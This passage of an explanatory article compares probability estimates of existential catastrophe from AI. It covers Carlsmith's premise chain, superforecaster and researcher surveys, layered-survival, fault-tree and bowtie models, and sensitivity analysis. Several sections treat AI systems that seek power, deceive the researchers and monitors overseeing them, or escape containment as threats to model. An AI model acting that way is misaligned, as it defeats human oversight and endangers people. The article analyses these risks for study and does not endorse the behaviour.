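| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that only look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| The outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
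| **All six, multiplied** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** |

Carlsmith thought he should probably add a percentage point or two to his estimate for power-seeking that led to catastrophe without meeting all six premises. When he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, he did not revise the probabilities he had given each premise.

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and more optimistic about the last three. They differed most on disempowerment, where his figure is eight times theirs. Damage of $1 trillion is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, so even a disaster that large would leave humans with most of the world's power. Carlsmith thought the situation would still look dire by then, but the superforecasters gave people a 95% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment. The gap on the last premise is also large, but Carlsmith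 sees that premise as mostly a matter of ethics, on which forecasters have no special authority.

When the superforecasters estimated the whole chain directly, they gave 1%, five times the product in the table. One possible reason is that the product of the medians can be lower than the median of the forecasters' own products. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 10% and 90%, another gives them 90% and 10%, and a third gives both 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying the two medians gives 1%, but the median of the forecasters' own products is 9%.

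Carlsmith moved his estimate only slightly towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. In a separate tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and specialists also ended with very different forecasts. A participant in that tournament commented on Carlsmith's post that his own group had barely argued.

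Both sets of numbers are now dated. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas, by 2070. The AI Futures Project now expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. But faster progress would not settle the disagreement, because even if the first two premises were certain, Carlsmith's remaining numbers would give an overall probability of about 10% and the superforecasters' about 0.3%.

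### What newer surveys add

The best-known survey of AI researchers, also from 2023, asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. The survey used several versions of the question, according to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran it. Most versions produced a median of 5%, and one produced 10%.

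Critics say such questions encourage alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many assumed an existential-risk perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. About 20,000 researchers received invitations and 2,778 responded, so people with strong views may have been overrepresented.

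*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This is evidence of widespread concern, but it doesn't provide a probability estimate, because a researcher could favour a slowdown whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

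The newest probabilities come from groups that are much less representative of AI researchers. One is the audience at a Harvard event about existential risk from AI, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Another is attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, most of whom lead or advise organisations working on these risks. Kauk asked 241 language models the researchers' question.

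| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Nearly the same question | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| 59 summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | The same question as the researchers | 10% | 10.2% |

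The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about the danger, and many of the summit's attendees work on it for a living. Their answers may be right, but they cannot show what experts in general believe. They also cannot show how far opinion has moved since 2023, because different people answered.

The language models' estimates varied much less than the researchers', with the middle 90% falling between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written, including published surveys. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher figures, but this does not show that those figures were based on better evidence. If the 241 models were trained on the same few sources for this question, their agreement provides almost no evidence beyond those sources.

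### Whether long chains make the estimate too low

Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of many premises produces a misleadingly small number. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so they may write 90% when they should write 99%. Doing this for each of ten premises reduces the combined probability from about 90% to 35%.

People may also fail to imagine what the earlier premises would mean if they were true. If misaligned systems have done $1 trillion of damage, it is likely that tests missed the problem and governments ignored warnings. Someone who pictures today's world with one large accident added will be too optimistic about what happens next.

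Carlsmith acknowledges both problems and a third, which is that the conclusion can be true even when a premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives to do so. His 5% estimate also covers only the takeover pathway. If each of the four pathways independently had a 5% chance of ending in civilisational failure, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

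Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed Carlsmith's report and argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. He gave 85% to the arrival of capable systems, 95% to alignment being much harder than building something people would deploy, and 95% to catastrophe if both hold, which multiply to about 77%. Eli Lifland, now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, objected in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith had framed the problem as avoiding a catastrophe instead of reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If people reached 2070 alive but surrounded by systems they could barely control, that would count as a success in Carlsmith's estimate.

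The opposite danger is that a vivid story makes its doubtful steps easy to miss. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave the higher probability because the invasion made the story easier to believe, but a break that follows an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason.

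In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith warns that not splitting a claim into steps can hide how many things must be true. This applies to Soares's last figure, a 95% probability of catastrophe once dangerous systems are in use, which combines serious damage, permanent disempowerment and a terrible outcome. If those three steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 98%.

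As a check, Carlsmith reduced his argument to three premises and again got about 5% (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20). The agreement is weak evidence, because he already knew the longer version's result and tried to keep the two consistent. With low and high estimates for each premise, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also worried that such specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and that most people he discussed the subject with were already concerned about it.

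### Four layers of survival

Cappelen and colleagues start from survival and ask what could bring it about. In their model, humanity survives if any one of four layers of protection holds:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Ban:** people agree to stop the research that would make it that powerful.
- **Alignment:** very powerful systems exist, but their goals do not lead them to destroy humanity.
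- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would.

The chance that each layer holds assumes that the earlier layers have failed. Cappelen and colleagues work out what several imaginary people would conclude.

| Outlook | Plateau holds | Ban holds | Alignment holds | Oversight holds | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
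| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Most hopeful about alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Most hopeful about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each layer's chance of failing. Destruction requires all four layers to fail, so their estimates of its probability differ by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561. Another imaginary person gives each layer between a 5% and a 25% chance of holding. The paper gives the resulting chance of destruction as roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

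Cappelen and colleagues argue that the true risk is at least 5%. If the first two layers together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight must together have more than a 75% chance of saving it in the remaining cases to keep the total risk below 5%. They consider this a strong position, but a 50% chance of success for each of these two layers is enough to reach 75%. Their argument is more persuasive over the thousands of years they have in mind, since oversight would have to keep working that long.

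The model also has the problem with long chains. Destruction requires every layer to fail, so the estimate falls whenever someone thinks of another layer. A fifth layer with an even chance of holding would halve every figure in the last column. On the other hand, progress in 2026 makes a technical plateau look less likely, and if the moderate optimist ruled one out, their estimate would double to 12.5%.

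### When the layers fail together

A common cause of failure can matter more than the reliability of any one layer. If four independent layers each fail half the time, all four fail together 6.25% of the time (0.5⁴).

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the world is hard, in which case each layer fails 90% of the time. Otherwise each layer fails 40% of the time. Each layer still fails half the time overall, since 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, but the chance that all four fail is more than twice what it would be if they failed independently.

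| Kind of world | Chance of this world | Chance that all four layers fail in it | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 0.9⁴ = 65.6% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary | 80% | 0.4⁴ = 2.6% | 2.0% |
| **Total** | | | **15.2%** |

Very fast AI progress could make the world hard in this sense. It would mean no plateau had arrived, and would leave less time to negotiate a ban, solve alignment or build reliable oversight. Systems that are good at deception would be another common cause, because they could mislead both the researchers who test their goals and the monitors that watch their actions.

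Someone who gives conditional probabilities, as Cappelen and colleagues require, can account for this. When the first layer fails, the chance that the world is hard rises from 20% to 36%, and the second layer's chance of failing rises from 50% to 58%. If the second layer also fails, the third layer's chance of failing is 68%, and if that fails too, the fourth's is 77%. But it is easy to judge each layer separately and give all four a 50% chance of failing.

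### Fault trees, bowties and branching trees

Engineers have more elaborate ways to combine risks, such as the fault tree, which starts with the outcome they want to avoid and works back through its possible causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. Two independent causes with chances of 10% and 20% give a combined chance of 2% at an AND gate and 28% at an OR gate.

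Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for an AI system that repeatedly improves itself until it can dominate the world. Six conditions must all be true for it to cause a catastrophe:

1. Self-improvement can produce superintelligence.
2. People build a system able to start the process.
3. Attempts to contain it fail.
4. Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
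5. It does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

OR gates lower in the tree represent alternatives, such as building the first system from a new design or by copying a human brain. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because many were highly uncertain and estimating them properly would have taken much more research. The tree instead shows which combinations of events lead to catastrophe and where safety measures could interrupt them. For example, confining a system affects the third condition, and a review board that blocks risky projects affects the second. The tree does not cover gradual disempowerment, because Barrett and Baum assume for their analysis that losing control is not in itself a catastrophe.

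A bowtie diagram puts an accident in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. In June 2026, researchers built one with the loss of human control over advanced AI in the middle. They listed six possible consequences and six threats that could cause the loss of control, including power-seeking, deception and malicious misuse. Each threat had two or three barriers that might prevent a loss of control, and each consequence had barriers that might limit the harm.

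The researchers took their inputs from published work and expert estimates. They gave most threats a 5% to 30% chance of occurring by 2070, and most preventive barriers a 30% to 80% chance of failing. A 20% threat with three barriers that each fail 60% of the time would contribute 0.2 × 0.6³, or about 4.3%. The researchers added up the six contributions and ran the calculation 1,000 times, drawing different inputs from the ranges each time. The median chance of losing control was 12.8%, and 90% of the runs fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

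That range is far too narrow to reflect the uncertainty about the future of AI. The simulation drew the inputs independently, so high values for some threats partly offset low values for others. They would not offset each other if experts overestimated or underestimated all the threats together. When the researchers moved all six threats to their low or high values at once, the result ranged from 8.2% to 17.9%. They also assumed that barriers fail independently, which ignores causes that could make several fail at once. The result's broad agreement with expert surveys is weak confirmation, because the inputs were also expert estimates.

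The simulation also gave an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10. The published formula multiplies severity by the chance of losing control, so this low figure does not measure how bad a loss of control would be.

Participants in the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built an online tree to help people compare their views. A user chooses an outcome and a period, such as an existential catastrophe within 30 years. The tree branches on whether AI makes that outcome more likely and whether the main danger comes from one system or several. The single-system branch splits again on whether the system understands what a catastrophe is and expects to cause one.

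The user enters the chance of each branch and the chance of catastrophe within it, and the tool combines them. Suppose there is a 60% chance that one system is the main danger, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a 40% chance that several are, with a 15% risk. The total is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 12%. Adding a premise to a chain automatically lowers the total, but splitting a branch in two does not, because the new branches together have to cover the same possibilities as the old one.

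The tool also calculates which inputs affect the total most and which disagreements explain the gap between two people's totals. Settling one disagreement can widen that gap. If a pessimist gives one branch a lower risk than an optimist does, and then adopts the optimist's figure, the pessimist's total rises further above the optimist's. The tree's usefulness depends on which branches it includes, and some readers objected that it left out the questions that most influenced their estimates, including how hard alignment is, how fast AI will progress and whether governments will agree on a strong treaty.

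### Whether the numbers mean anything

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, puts the risk at 10% to 20%. Axios reports that he also told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Other public estimates range from 20% (Elon Musk) to 99.99% (the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy). Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, considers the danger much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

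Hinton is right that no established method produces these figures. When a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 100 days, anyone can check whether it rained on about ten of them. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction would happen at most once and nobody would be left to check them. People can check predictions about earlier steps, such as when AI will automate research, but a good record on those would be only weak evidence of good judgement about disempowerment.

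A guess can still show what an informed person believes. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, believes there is a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). His work gives him evidence that outsiders lack, though people who choose a career in AI safety are probably more worried than average to begin with.

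Hubinger's figure is similar to Carlsmith's revised one but much more alarming, because it covers only extinction and a far shorter period. At a constant 10% per decade, the total risk would reach about 37% by 2070, though the risk may not be constant, since the next few years could be unusually dangerous. Because Hubinger gives one number instead of six separate ones, readers can't tell which premises Hubinger considers more likely than Carlsmith did, which makes the estimate harder to dispute.

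Describing risk without numbers can also mislead readers. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reader might take that to mean 2% and another 40%. Carlsmith gave numbers partly to prevent such misunderstandings, but asked readers not to take them too seriously.

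Some decisions do not require a precise estimate. Suppose a one-year delay in AI development would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth. If that chance is 10%, the delay would save, on average, 80 million of today's eight billion people. If it is 0.2%, the delay would save 1.6 million. Either figure could justify expensive precautions, but the difference matters when a precaution would also cause deaths, for example by delaying new medicines.

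### Which premises move the result most

In a simple chain, halving the probability of any premise halves the result, so the most important premises are those whose probabilities are most uncertain. Carlsmith's first two premises are already fairly high, so setting both to 100% would only double his estimate. Setting the third to 100% as well would raise it to about 25%. Replacing his 40% for the disempowerment premise with the superforecasters' 5% would lower his estimate the most, to 0.6%. Replacing any other single number with theirs would leave it at about 2% or more.

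Common causes can matter more than individual barriers. In the hard-world example, raising one layer's failure rate in the ordinary world from 40% to 50% increases the total only from 15.2% to 15.7%, while raising the chance of a hard world from 20% to 30% increases the total to about 21%. Finding out whether containment, monitoring and shutdown share a weakness could therefore be more useful than measuring one of their failure rates very precisely.

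For misuse and accidents, the final probability depends heavily on whether survivors would rebuild. If the chance of a global catastrophe is 10% and survivors would rebuild 90% of the time, the chance of permanent collapse or extinction is 1%. If they would rebuild 99% of the time, it is 0.1%. Better evidence about recovery could therefore change the estimate tenfold, even if the estimated chance of a catastrophe stayed the same.

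The difficulty of alignment affects several pathways, but not all in the same direction. If developers could make AI systems reliably follow instructions, the chances of takeover and of gradual disempowerment through misaligned systems would fall sharply. But the chance of a permanent dictatorship might rise, because coup plotters could also rely on the systems.
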